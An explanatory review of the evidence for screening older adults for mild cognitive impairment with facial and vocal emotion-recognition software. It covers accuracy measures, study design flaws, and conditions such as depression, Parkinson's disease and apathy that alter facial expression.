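# Using emotion recognition to screen for cognitive impairment: the evidence and the clinical risks

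## Mild cognitive impairment, screening and emotion recognition

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking, beyond what is normal for age, in a person who still manages daily life. Doctors usually look for it with short paper tests and interviews, and specialist clinics add longer sets of tests and brain scans. Some researchers propose using emotion recognition, in which software infers a person's emotion from a recording of their face, voice or brain signals. They would then use the inferred emotion to estimate whether an older person is impaired.

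### MCI and dementia

Dementia is a group of symptoms that several diseases can cause. The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026) defines it as a loss of memory, language or other thinking abilities that is severe enough to interfere with daily activities and is not explained by another medical condition. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is less severe, but the boundary between the two is not sharp. In the association's staging of Alzheimer's disease, people at the stage that roughly matches MCI may take longer to sort out their bills or medication but can still do so.

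Alzheimer's disease, in which clumps of the protein beta-amyloid and tangles of the protein tau build up while nerve cells die, accounts for an estimated 60% to 80% of dementia cases. Damaged blood vessels in the brain are the sole cause in 5% to 10%. Lewy bodies, clumps of a different protein, account on their own for about 5% of cases in older people. Frontotemporal degeneration causes about 3% of dementia in studies that include people over 65, and it tends to change personality and behaviour before memory. These causes often occur together. In one autopsy study of 447 older people whom doctors believed to have Alzheimer's dementia, only 3% had the brain changes of Alzheimer's alone, 82% had those changes plus at least one other type, and 15% had only other types. Depression, drug side effects, thyroid problems and untreated sleep apnoea can also mimic dementia, sometimes reversibly. Depression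 matters most for screening with emotion recognition because it alters the face and voice as well as the test score.

MCI has a similar mix of causes. Gabb, Harding and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes reported in interventional studies for mild cognitive impairment*, explain that MCI is usually classified as amnestic if it affects memory and non-amnestic if it does not, and that either type can involve one area of thinking or several. They add that tests for the underlying disease are mostly limited to specialist clinics and research, so patients and their doctors often don't know the cause or likely course.

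No single test is enough to diagnose mild cognitive impairment. According to *Longitudinal Patterns and Predictors of Cognitive Impairment Classification Stability*, the usual criteria are poor performance on objective tests and a complaint of decline, in someone who still functions independently. Two short paper tests are especially common. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) has 11 items and a maximum of 30 points, and covers orientation, registering and recalling words, attention and calculation, and language. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), also out of 30, takes 10 to 12 minutes and adds abstract reasoning, planning and visuospatial tasks.

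The MMSE works fairly well for dementia. The US Preventive Services Task Force pooled 14 studies in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) and found that the test flagged 89% of people with dementia and cleared 90% of those without. It is much worse at finding MCI. The review *Emotion expressions and cognitive impairments in the elderly* (2024) reports that it detects around 18% of cases. Parsapoor, Ghodrati and colleagues conclude in *AI and Non AI Assessments for Dementia* (2023) that clinicians cannot rely on it to detect MCI, and they rate the MoCA higher.

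The surveys in the town of Hisayama, Japan, are an example of careful diagnosis in practice. About 95% of residents aged 65 or over join each survey, and they take the MMSE first. Psychiatrists then give a full battery of tests to anyone who scores below 26 or whom the team suspects of impairment, and specialists adjudicate every case of MCI and dementia. Takabatake, Ohara and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors*, followed 380 cases of MCI from these surveys for five years (some residents count twice because they were included in both survey periods). The table compares their results with those of a hospital sample from *The predictive power of neuropsychological measures in MCI*.

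| Group | Follow-up | Back to normal | Still MCI | Dementia | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hisayama, all (380) | 5 years | 31.3% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 14.0% |
| Hisayama, under 75 (123) | 5 years | 51.2% | 26.8% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Hisayama, 75 and over (257) | 5 years | 21.8% | 26.9% | 34.2% | 17.1% |
| Hospital patients (349) | about 3 years | 3.4% | 58.7% | 37.8% | no figure |

Part of the large gap between the town and hospital figures probably comes from how people got into each sample. Hospital patients usually arrive because somebody has noticed a problem, whereas the Hisayama team tested nearly everyone. An older meta-analysis, *Rate of progression of mild cognitive impairment to dementia* (2009), found the same pattern, with 39.2% of people with MCI progressing to dementia in specialist settings and 21.9% in population studies. A tool for screening the public would be used on people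 more like the residents of Hisayama, but most of the widely quoted figures are closer to the specialist one. *Should all MCI with Alzheimer's biological diagnosis receive anti-amyloid therapy?* (Rossini and Pappalettera, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 66 clinical studies in which 41.5% progressed, at 10.9% a year overall. The yearly rate was 13.1% in three-year studies and 7.8% in studies longer than five years, so multiplying a one-year figure by ten would badly overstate the ten-year risk.

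Some people who revert from MCI to normal cognition later decline again. Among Hisayama residents who had reverted after five years, 48.1% were still normal five years later, 32.7% had MCI again and 5.8% had dementia.

A label based on one test score is even less reliable. In the trial *Computerised cognitive training combined with nutritional counseling in mild cognitive impairment*, all 228 people in the main analysis had a MoCA score of 24 or less at the start. Six months later, 55% scored above 24. The four arms, which combined different training programmes and diets, did not differ. Because there was no untreated group, the trial cannot show whether people really improved, had become practised at the test, or had scored unusually low on the first day. Whatever the reason, software trained on a single MoCA score is trained on a label that may change within months.

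### Screening, case-finding and diagnosis

Screening means testing people who have not gone to their family doctor with symptoms, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025). The USPSTF likewise limits it to people aged 65 or over without recognised signs. Case-finding starts from a sign or complaint, such as a daughter's report that her father keeps missing appointments or a patient's acute confusion in hospital, which a clinician follows up with a test. Diagnosis establishes whether the person has the condition and what is causing it, which can require blood tests, scans and a full neuropsychological evaluation. The USPSTF states that brief screening tests do not diagnose MCI or dementia.

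A vendor can sell the same software for all three uses, but evidence that it works for one does not show that it works for the others. Researchers who recruit their impaired volunteers from a memory clinic are testing something much closer to case-finding than to screening.

Neither the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) nor the UK National Screening Committee recommends population screening with existing tests. The USPSTF concluded in 2020 that there was too little evidence to weigh benefit against harm, which it says is not a recommendation for or against screening. It is now updating that statement. In a November 2025 paper, the UK committee's staff asked it to keep advising against a screening programme because they had found no treatment studies of people whose MCI was detected through population screening.

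One reason researchers want another screening tool is that primary care fails to recognise between 29% and 76% of patients with dementia, according to the USPSTF. Most paper tests also need a trained person to give them, and brain scans are expensive and stressful. A camera in a care home or on a video call requires almost no effort from the patient, and *Emotion expressions and cognitive impairments in the elderly* argues for building one into daily routines to give staff frequent, contactless updates at relatively low cost. In *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang (2026) also see a use for the technology in remote areas with few doctors. Early detection now has a benefit it used to lack, because two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slow Alzheimer's disease at the stage of MCI or mild dementia. The cost argument is weaker once follow-up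 is included, because everyone the tool flags needs a proper assessment. Cameras also now compete with a blood test for tau, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025 and which primary care doctors can use to rule out Alzheimer's changes in people aged 55 or over with symptoms.

### From a recording to a label

An emotion-based tool typically works through five steps.

1. It records the person. A camera or microphone runs during a conversation, a memory test or a set of film clips that researchers chose to provoke emotion. Some systems use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes pick up the brain's electrical activity.
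2. It finds the useful segment. For video, a face detector discards everything that is not a face. One common method, the Viola-Jones algorithm, applies a cascade of quick checks on image features and rejects non-faces stage by stage. For audio, the software has to cut out silence and the interviewer's voice.
3. It extracts features. Many face tools use the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It describes an expression as a set of numbered muscle movements, called action units, each with an intensity from 0 to 5. Unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and both are active in a happy face. Voice tools measure such things as pitch, loudness and pauses.
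4. It outputs an emotion, either as a category such as happiness, sadness or fear, or as a position on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. The commercial program FaceReader learned to do this from more than 10,000 images of faces.
5. It passes those outputs, often as averages over the whole recording, to a second classifier. Researchers have trained this one on people whose cognitive status they already know. It produces a score, and a cut-off turns the score into "impaired" or "not impaired".

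In 2022, Fei and colleagues showed emotional videos to 61 older people, ran footage of their reactions through an emotion-recognition network, and trained a classifier on the network's output to match each person's MoCA result.

The final label depends on two inferences, first from face to emotion and then from emotion to impairment, and either can be wrong when the other is right. A man with Parkinson's disease may be amused but have a face that barely moves (hypomimia), and the emotion model will output "neutral". A recently widowed woman may look sad because she is sad, and the impairment classifier may still flag her even though the emotion model is right. Facial expression and feeling can also differ in dementia itself. Pressman and colleagues, whose work the 2024 review summarises, found that people with frontotemporal dementia showed less emotion on their faces than they reported feeling.

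Accurate screening does not show that the emotion recognition works. If the emotion model tends to label wrinkled faces "sad" and the impaired volunteers are older than the healthy ones, its errors alone would separate the two groups. The tool would then look accurate even if it identified no one's emotion correctly.

Many systems in this literature do not use emotion recognition. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang tabulate nine studies that use the face to detect cognitive impairment, and in most of them the classifier works directly from images, facial landmarks or muscle movements. Umeda-Kameyama and colleagues, for instance, gave neural networks front-on portraits of people who were not reacting to anything. Such a study may show that faces carry information about cognition, but it is not evidence that emotion does. For the reference standard, the measure treated as the truth, seven of the nine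 studies used MMSE or MoCA scores and two used a clinical diagnosis. A tool that learns to reproduce the MMSE will tend to miss the MCI cases that the MMSE misses.

### Emotion recognition and emotion perception

Papers on dementia also use "emotion recognition" to mean the patient's own ability to recognise emotions in other people. A psychologist shows the patient photographs of faces, asks which emotion each one shows, and counts the correct answers. A clearer name for this ability is emotion perception. It belongs to social cognition, one of the six areas of thinking in the American Psychiatric Association's definition of dementia, so a poor score can be part of the impairment itself. Like other cognitive tests, this one has right and wrong answers and requires the patient's cooperation, whereas with a camera tool the patient may just be chatting.

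In a sales brochure or a literature search, it is easy to confuse a patient's ability to recognize emotions with software that recognizes emotions in the patient's face. A finding that people with MCI struggle to name fear in photographs does not show whether a camera can detect MCI from their own faces. If the patient supplies the emotion label in a study, the study is about emotion perception.

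### Accuracy measures

Take an invented group of 100 older people, of whom 20 have MCI by the reference standard, and a tool that gives these results.

| | Tool flags | Tool clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No MCI | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of impaired people the tool flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of unimpaired people it does not flag, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all people it labels correctly, here 78 of 100 (14 plus 64), or 78%.

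The tool's 78% accuracy is below the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by giving everyone the label of the larger group. Labeling all 100 people as not having MCI would be 80% accurate. The tool is still more useful, because it finds 14 people with MCI whom the baseline would miss. Accuracy hides this difference when one group is much larger than the other.

Macro F1 is one attempt to fix this. For each group it combines precision, the share of people given a label who actually belong to that group, with recall, the share of the group who were given the right label. For MCI the precision is 14 of 30, or 47%, which depends heavily on how common MCI is among the people tested. Recall is the same as sensitivity, 70%. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 0.56. The same calculation for the unimpaired group gives 0.85, and macro F1 is the average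 of the two scores, 0.71. The program that clears everyone scores 0 for the MCI group and 0.89 for the unimpaired group, so its macro F1 is 0.44.

The table reflects one cut-off. If the clinic lowers it, the tool will catch more people with MCI and wrongly flag more people without it. The area under the curve (AUC) measures the underlying score without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that the tool ranks a random impaired person above a random unimpaired one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 20 impaired and 80 unimpaired people there are 1,600 pairs, and an AUC of 0.80 means the tool puts 1,280 in the right order. A clinic still needs the sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off it will use.

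All of these numbers depend on whom the researchers tested. Studies in this field are small, so most rely on cross-validation. With 100 people, for example, researchers might make five groups of 20, train the software on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the test group. This works if they split by person. But if each person contributes ten video clips and the researchers shuffle all 1,000 clips before splitting, clips of the same person will end up in both the training and test data. The classifier can then score well by matching a face, or the wallpaper behind it, to a label it has already seen. A subject-independent test prevents this by keeping all of a person's clips in either the training or the test data.

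Even a subject-independent test can draw all its participants from one clinic, recruited the same way and filmed with the same camera. External validation means testing the finished tool on a dataset collected elsewhere. According to Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang, none of the nine face studies did this, and the participants in each came mainly from a single ethnic group.

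## How cognitive decline and other conditions change emotional expression

Emotion recognition can help detect MCI only if MCI changes the emotion people show. Few researchers have directly tested whether it does. Most studies of expression in cognitive decline compare healthy people with people who already have Alzheimer's dementia, and their findings conflict on whether patients show less emotion or more.

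### Expression in MCI

The strongest evidence that cognitive decline changes emotional expression comes from *AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). In this Taiwanese study, 20 people with healthy cognition, 20 with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 20 with dementia watched short films while software classed their reactions as positive, negative or neutral. During a cheerful 14-second clip, 13 of the healthy people reacted positively, compared with 4 of those with MCI and none of those with dementia. During a sad 48-second clip, 12 healthy people reacted negatively, compared with one person in each of the other groups. Almost everyone else with MCI or dementia stayed neutral.

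The gap was smaller during another cheerful clip, which lasted 52 seconds. Fifteen healthy people and nine with MCI looked pleased, but this difference did not meet the strict significance threshold used to allow for multiple comparisons. After adjustment for age and education, the average time to a first expression was 29 seconds in the healthy group, 33 in the MCI group and 48 in the dementia group. People with MCI may react late rather than not at all, or the longer clip may have been funnier.

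The groups also differed in age and in how they were recruited. Yang and colleagues recruited healthy volunteers through flyers and word of mouth, and people with MCI from neurology clinics. The average age was 61.5 for the healthy volunteers and 69.1 for the people with MCI. The researchers adjusted reaction times for age and education, but not for depression or apathy, and did not adjust the counts of pleased and sad faces at all.

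In a smaller study, *Facial emotion mimicry in older adults with and without cognitive impairments* (Gerłowska, Dmitruk and Rejdak, 2021), seven healthy people, seven with MCI and seven with Alzheimer's disease copied the faces in a set of photographs. A depth camera recorded each attempt, and an algorithm compared it with the person's own happy, sad or angry face, recorded earlier while they recalled events from their life. The study found no difference between the groups in how often they showed each emotion or how well it matched. With seven people in each group, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The patients reacted at a different speed from the healthy people, so the researchers picked out the peak of each reaction by hand, which would have hidden the effect if MCI mainly delays expression.

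Studies disagree even on whether cognitive impairment reduces or increases emotional expression. Yang's patients showed little facial expression, whereas *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2022) reported more expression overall, and more of it negative, in people with low MoCA scores.

### Less expression or more in Alzheimer's disease

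Older studies of Alzheimer's disease disagree in the same way. *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease* (Cannavacciuolo, Paparella and colleagues, 2023) supports the view that expression is reduced. The researchers filmed 24 people with Parkinson's disease, 24 with Alzheimer's disease and 24 healthy people of similar age. Fifteen neurologists, who did not know the diagnoses, watched a minute of each person's face at rest and scored it from 0 (normal) to 4 (fixed). The researchers counted a median score of 2 or more as hypomimia, which they found in 19 of the Parkinson's patients, 14 of the Alzheimer's patients and 6 of the healthy people.

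Hypomimia alone would have distinguished these Alzheimer's patients from the healthy group with 58% sensitivity and 75% specificity. The patients' average MMSE score was 17, so most were well past MCI, the stage at which any effect is likely to be weaker. The neurologists' agreement with one another was also barely above chance, at 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The patients then posed six emotions on request, and the neurologists tried to name each one from a still image. The neurologists did worse with both patient groups than with the healthy people, and equally badly with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. But besides an intact face, posing requires the patient to understand the instruction, imagine the emotion and move the right muscles deliberately. Some people with Alzheimer's disease have apraxia, which makes deliberate movements difficult even though the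 muscles work.

Seidl and colleagues (2012) recorded people with Alzheimer's disease as they looked at emotional and neutral images, and coded their facial movements. Greater cognitive deficits were associated with fewer specific expressions, but with more facial expression once the researchers controlled for apathy, the loss of motivation and emotional response that often accompanies dementia.

An invented example shows how both results can hold in the same patients. Suppose that a five-point drop in MMSE score by itself adds two facial expressions a minute, because patients have less control over their faces, but usually brings enough apathy to remove three. The more impaired patients would then show one fewer expression per minute overall, but two more when compared with less impaired patients who are equally apathetic. A screening camera records the net result, so a lively patient and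 an apathetic one with the same degree of impairment can get opposite screening results.

Apathy is probably not the whole explanation, because the studies differ in at least five other ways. In their review, Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang found no consensus on whether people with Alzheimer's disease or dementia show less expression or more, and concluded that this varies with the person and the context.

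How much expression a study finds can depend on the task, the emotion measured and the setting. The hypomimia figures came from faces at rest, while Seidl's patients were reacting to pictures, and a person whose resting face is stiff may still react to a picture of a baby. Total expression can also rise while smiles become rarer. In one study that Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang describe, people with Alzheimer's-type dementia showed more negative expressions than healthy people did in response to sad stories. However, researchers who filmed people with severe dementia during routine care found reduced expression. Stress, pain or upsetting material may bring out more expression, particularly in people who have lost some control over their emotions or facial muscles.

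The effect of disease stage on facial expression is unclear. Cannavacciuolo and colleagues found that hypomimia (reduced facial expression) was somewhat worse in patients who had been ill for longer, but patients with hypomimia did not have significantly lower MMSE scores than those without it (22.5 against 24.2). They did much worse on a motor examination, partly because so many of them had Parkinson's disease, so hypomimia in that sample was a better guide to motor impairment than to cognitive impairment. In Yang's study, the faces of people with MCI and people with dementia were also hard to tell apart, so facial expression may be a poor guide to how far cognitive decline has progressed.

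Changes in emotional expression also depend on the underlying disease. Jiang and colleagues summarise literature reporting that slack faces are more common in dementia with Lewy bodies and that people with Parkinson's disease dementia also have hypomimia (reduced facial expression). Frontotemporal dementia can instead increase some emotional reactions. In *Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, Hua, Sible and colleagues (2018) note that most patients with the behavioural form become less sensitive to negative emotional cues, but some become more sensitive to positive ones. A tool trained to link a still face with impairment could miss impairment in patients whose disease makes them react more.

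### Apathy

If apathy explains much of the flat expression, a tool sold as a cognitive test may largely measure apathy. The most direct evidence comes from *Correlations Between Facial Expressivity and Apathy in Elderly People With Neurocognitive Disorders* (Zeghari, König and colleagues, 2021), which studied 63 people at a memory centre in Nice. Of these, 39 had a mild neurocognitive disorder, 17 had a major one and 7 had only a memory complaint. A tablet filmed each person describing a happy event and an unhappy event from their life, for up to a minute each. Software measured 17 facial action units, and clinicians rated three parts of apathy: loss of interest, loss of initiative and emotional blunting.

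The analysis controlled for depression and MMSE score. Patients with more blunting moved their faces less intensely during the unhappy story, but the correlation was weak (−0.26), which corresponds to about 7% of the variation between patients. No other overall measure of facial movement correlated significantly with apathy.

The results for individual muscles need more caution, although they look stronger, with correlations as large as −0.63. Seventeen action units, each measured in two ways, in two stories, against four apathy scores, and separately for men and women, make 544 correlations. About 27 of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone, and Zeghari and colleagues list 27. All 27 are negative, whereas chance would normally produce some of each sign, so it is plausible that apathetic people have stiller faces in general. However, the correlations are not independent,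 and the findings about particular muscles may well fail to replicate. The researchers call the study exploratory and acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple tests.

Clinicians judge emotional blunting partly by watching the patient's face during the interview, so their ratings should correlate with facial expression even if the face revealed little about what the patient felt.

Zeghari and colleagues cite evidence that apathy raises the risk of dementia, so a tool that detected only apathy might do slightly better than guessing at predicting dementia. But it would flag an apathetic person whose thinking is normal and miss a cheerful person whose memory is failing. Clinicians can assess apathy by asking the patient and a relative about interests, initiative and emotional response. Apathy can look like depression, but the two are worth distinguishing because antidepressants can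 make apathy worse.

### Felt and displayed emotion

A person with a blank face may still feel emotion. The review *Deficits in emotion processing in Alzheimer's disease* describes an experiment in which Mograbi and colleagues showed four films to 22 people with Alzheimer's disease and 21 healthy people, and asked them how they felt. The patients' feelings fitted the films, although they reacted less strongly than the healthy group to negative material. So their feelings seem to survive in large part, but a sad clip may produce less sadness for them to show. Control of expression can also weaken. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which people with Alzheimer's disease were less able than healthy people to exaggerate a positive expression when asked.

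Facial expressions also did not match patients' own reports in a Japanese rehabilitation programme. Kamiya, Osawa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring emotion recognition in patients with mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer’s dementia*, filmed 14 people with MCI and 16 with Alzheimer's disease during aerobic exercise, cognitive training, handicrafts, and a task that combined stepping in time with answering questions. Commercial software scored each face for seven emotions. The Alzheimer's group scored higher for fear and surprise during the combined task, and the MCI group scored higher for joy during handicrafts. Yet both groups rated the handicrafts as equally fun, at about 8.5 out of 10, and the software's joy scores did not correlate with reported fun in either group.

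That mismatch has several possible explanations, and the study cannot separate them. The patients may have felt joy without showing it. They may have forgotten by the end of the session how they felt during it, or given a polite answer. Or the software may have missed their smiles, since everyone wore a transparent mask and it could analyse only about half the footage.

The differences between the groups are also tentative. Four activities and seven emotions make 28 comparisons, of which one or two would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Kamiya and colleagues also excluded every moment when the software rated the face as mostly neutral, which makes sense in a session full of pauses but removes the signal that Yang and colleagues found. Because there was no healthy group, the study cannot show whether people with MCI looked different from people without impairment. It is better evidence that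 the activity changes the expression, so the same patient could get quite different scores when cutting paper and when stepping to a beat.

Pressman found that patients with frontotemporal dementia show less emotion than they report feeling, but this is not the only pattern reported. Carr, Ashla and colleagues (2018), in *Screening for Emotional Expression in Frontotemporal Dementia*, presented emotional stories to eight people with the behavioural form, eight with Alzheimer's disease and eight healthy people. When the stories were intense, the frontotemporal patients matched the other groups in both the distress they reported and the emotion on their faces. The review *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* also describes blunted expression, especially when the emotional content is mild. A difference in expression may therefore appear during a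 bland conversation but not during a gripping film. Carr's groups were too small to settle the question, but the result is a reason to choose films carefully.

The practical danger is that care staff will treat the software's output as the patient's feelings. If the output is "neutral", they should still ask whether the patient is in pain or upset.

### Emotion perception in MCI

The evidence on how well people with MCI recognise emotions in others is also mixed. *Emotion recognition and processing in patients with mild cognitive impairment* (Morellini, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 studies. People with MCI did as well as healthy people in four studies and worse in another four. In the remaining seven, the result depended on the test, the emotion or the type of MCI. The studies each included between 10 and 92 people with MCI, and they used many different tests. Any deficits tended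 to affect negative emotions such as fear and anger.

Moreira, Costa and colleagues (2021) report one of the firmer positive results in *Impaired Recognition of Facial and Vocal Emotions in Mild Cognitive Impairment*. They tested how well 32 people with MCI and 33 healthy people recognised emotions in photographs of faces and in sounds such as laughter and crying. The MCI group did much worse on both, and hearing loss, sight loss and low mood did not explain the difference. By contrast, in *Emotional Processing in Healthy Ageing, Mild Cognitive Impairment, and Alzheimer’s Disease*, people with MCI were as good as healthy people at picking out a face by its expression, and only the Alzheimer's group had trouble.

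A group difference in perception does not make a good screening test. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Social cognition assessment in Chinese adults with mild cognitive impairment*, found six Chinese studies that all reported some deficit in MCI, but only one gave accuracy figures. That study's test of recognising sadness flagged 81% to 91% of people with MCI, but its specificity was 39%, so it also flagged about 61% of people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment.

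The ability to recognise emotions also varies with mood. *An Association between Depression and Emotion Recognition from the Facial Expression* found that people with MCI who were more depressed were worse at recognising happiness. In *Facial emotion recognition is associated with executive functions and depression scores*, Buçgün, Korkmaz and Öyekçin (2024) found that emotion recognition in people with Alzheimer's disease was related to executive function (planning and control of attention) and depression scores, but not to the stage of dementia.

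A person can fail to name the emotion in a photograph and still laugh at a grandchild's joke, so none of these results applies to a camera tool that measures expression. Poor perception could still affect an expression test, because a person who doesn't realise a film is sad has no reason to look sad. When a patient stays neutral, it helps to ask what happened in the film before drawing conclusions about their emotions.

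### Other causes of altered expression

Many things besides cognitive decline can change a patient's facial expression or voice, and researchers often exclude people affected by them. Yang and colleagues excluded people with Parkinson's disease, facial paralysis after a stroke, or psychiatric drug use that could affect expression. Kamiya and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of depression. These exclusions are sensible in a small experiment, but the resulting accuracy figures do not apply to the excluded patients, who are common in clinics for older people.

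The direction of the error depends on the training data. A tool trained on patients like Yang's will tend to flag a still face, while one trained on patients like Jiang's will tend to flag a face that shows a lot of negative emotion. A clinic should ask the vendor which pattern raises the score. The directions in the table are inferred from how such tools work, since hardly anyone has measured these errors. "Clears" means the condition could hide a real impairment.

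| Condition | Tool that flags a still face | Tool that flags negative expression | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Flags | Flags | Depression questionnaire, recent losses |
| Parkinson's disease | Flags | Usually clears | Tremor, stiffness, slowness, time of last dose |
| Stroke | Flags | May flag if one corner of the mouth droops | Ask for a smile and raised eyebrows |
| Antipsychotics, sedatives, some anti-nausea drugs | Flags | Usually clears | Medication list with start dates |
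| Poor hearing or sight | Flags | May flag if the person squints or strains | Glasses and hearing aids on; ask about the film |
| Dental problems | Flags if the person hides their teeth | Flags if they are in pain | Look in the mouth; ask about pain and dentures |
| Culture of emotional restraint | Flags | Clears | Ask family; ask whom the developers tested |
| Test anxiety | Clears, unless the person freezes | Flags | Ask; repeat on another day after a chat |

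Depression is the hardest of these conditions to dismiss, because it makes a positive result more likely with both kinds of tool. Zeghari and colleagues cite work by Girard and colleagues in which people with more severe depression smiled less and showed more contempt. A positive depression questionnaire doesn't rule out MCI, but the clinician should treat the depression and then repeat the cognitive tests before relying on the software's result.

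In Parkinson's disease, the score may depend on the time of day. Hypomimia (reduced facial expression) occurs in up to 70% of patients and often improves with levodopa, the main drug treatment. Cannavacciuolo and colleagues tested their patients in the morning before their usual medication, when the face is probably stiffest. A tool might flag a patient at 8 a.m. but pass the same patient two hours later, after medication, with no change in thinking. Many people with Parkinson's disease also speak quietly and in a monotone.

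Antipsychotics can produce the same stiff face in people who do not have Parkinson's disease, because they block dopamine. Long-term use sometimes causes involuntary movements of the lips and tongue, which software may count as expression. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people with dementia who are agitated, so when a care home resident seems less expressive, the change may have started with a new prescription. Staff can check the date of the change against the medication record, but only the prescriber should adjust the dose.

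After a stroke, weakness on one side of the face distorts any measurement that assumes the two sides match. Some patients also laugh or cry without feeling amused or sad, which would lead a tool to record a strong emotion they don't feel. Stroke is a common cause of cognitive impairment, so a patient flagged because of these errors may still be impaired. A patient with new facial droop needs emergency care.

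Poor sight and hearing are the easiest problems to correct. Before showing their films, Yang and colleagues checked that each person could follow them, asked people to wear their usual glasses and turned up the volume where necessary. A clinic can do the same in a minute. Dental pain is easy to miss in someone who has trouble describing it. According to Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang, pain typically lowers the brow, tightens the eyes, wrinkles the nose and raises the upper lip, and software may score some of those movements as disgust or anger. Loose or missing dentures change the shape of a smile and the sound of speech.

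Cultural differences are harder to check in a single appointment. Liu and colleagues point out that Chinese social norms often favour emotional restraint, and that researchers increasingly doubt whether the six basic emotions behind most of these tools are universal. A tool developed on expressive American volunteers may flag reserved patients in any country. A single recording can't show whether a patient's quiet manner is new, but a relative who has known the patient for decades can say.

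Test anxiety can make a healthy person look either healthy or impaired. During the memory and arithmetic questions of the MMSE, 17 of Yang's 20 healthy people showed some expression, often a negative one, compared with 9 of the 20 with MCI. The researchers interpreted those frowns as signs of effort or frustration. On that reading, a healthy person's worried expression would make them look healthy, but a tool that links negative emotion with impairment could count it against them.

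## Whether software reads emotion correctly in people with cognitive impairment

Developers train emotion recognition software on photographs or video clips of faces that raters have labelled by emotion. When the software outputs "sad", the face resembles those that raters called sad. The person may not feel sad, and hardly anyone has checked whether the software's output matches what people with cognitive impairment feel.

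The case for doubt has three steps:

1. The software learned how faces relate to emotions from people who were mostly young and healthy.
2. Cognitive decline may change that relation.
3. So the label "sad" may not mean sadness in the people a clinic wants to screen.

There is strong evidence that young adults are overrepresented in the training data. *Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) examined nine collections of images and video used to train and test software that detects action units (individual facial movements). Four coders estimated ages where the publishers had not given them. Of about 1.07 million frames, 71% showed someone between 20 and 30. Research aimed at older people relies on similar material. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 such studies and found that the most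 common training set was FER-2013, which contains about 36,000 internet images and does not record people's ages.

The evidence that cognitive decline changes the relation between facial expression and emotion is weaker. Yang's patients with MCI mostly kept a neutral face, Jiang's low scorers showed more expression than healthy people, and some patients feel emotions that they do not display. These findings are enough to say that software may mislabel emotion in people with cognitive impairment, but not to predict how often or in which direction.

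Using emotion recognition for screening is also circular. Suppose a man keeps a blank face through a comedy. He may have found it dull, or he may have enjoyed it and not shown it because of cognitive impairment. Choosing between these readings requires knowing whether he is impaired, which is what the clinic is trying to find out. Training separate models on healthy people and people with MCI would not help, because the clinic would not know which one to use.

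One way to address this is to train a single model on both groups, using participants' own reports of what they felt as labels. These reports may be less reliable in people with memory problems, but asking immediately after each film reduces this problem. The MECO study, described below, took this approach.

### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

Psychologists also disagree about how much a face reveals in healthy people. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and questioned whether the research is strong enough to justify how technology companies, schools and federal agents use it. They found that typical studies miss much of the real-life variation in how people convey emotions and interpret them in others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression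 Research Outlined in New Report*.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies that had measured whether six emotions appear together with their textbook facial expressions. For complete expressions, coded muscle by muscle, they found an average co-occurrence of 0.13. Read as a proportion, that means the full expression accompanied the emotion about one time in eight. They concluded that there was no meaningful association.

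A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), interprets the same analyses differently. It argues that the association between emotions and these signals is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects previously reported in that field and personality research.

Both readings can be right, because a strong association across many people can still be a poor guide to one person at one moment. In an invented example, a person is sad for 100 of 1,000 moments and makes a sad face in 13 of them. In the other 900 moments they make the same face 27 times, perhaps from tiredness or concentration. The sad face is more than four times as common when the person is sad. Even so, software that detected sad faces perfectly would miss 87 of the 100 sad moments, and 27 of its 40 alerts would be false.

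Some emotions may be easier to read than others. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Even these professionals did not reach that level for sadness or anger. Viewers' judgements also changed when they read the scenario along with the photograph, and a camera tool normally doesn't have that context.

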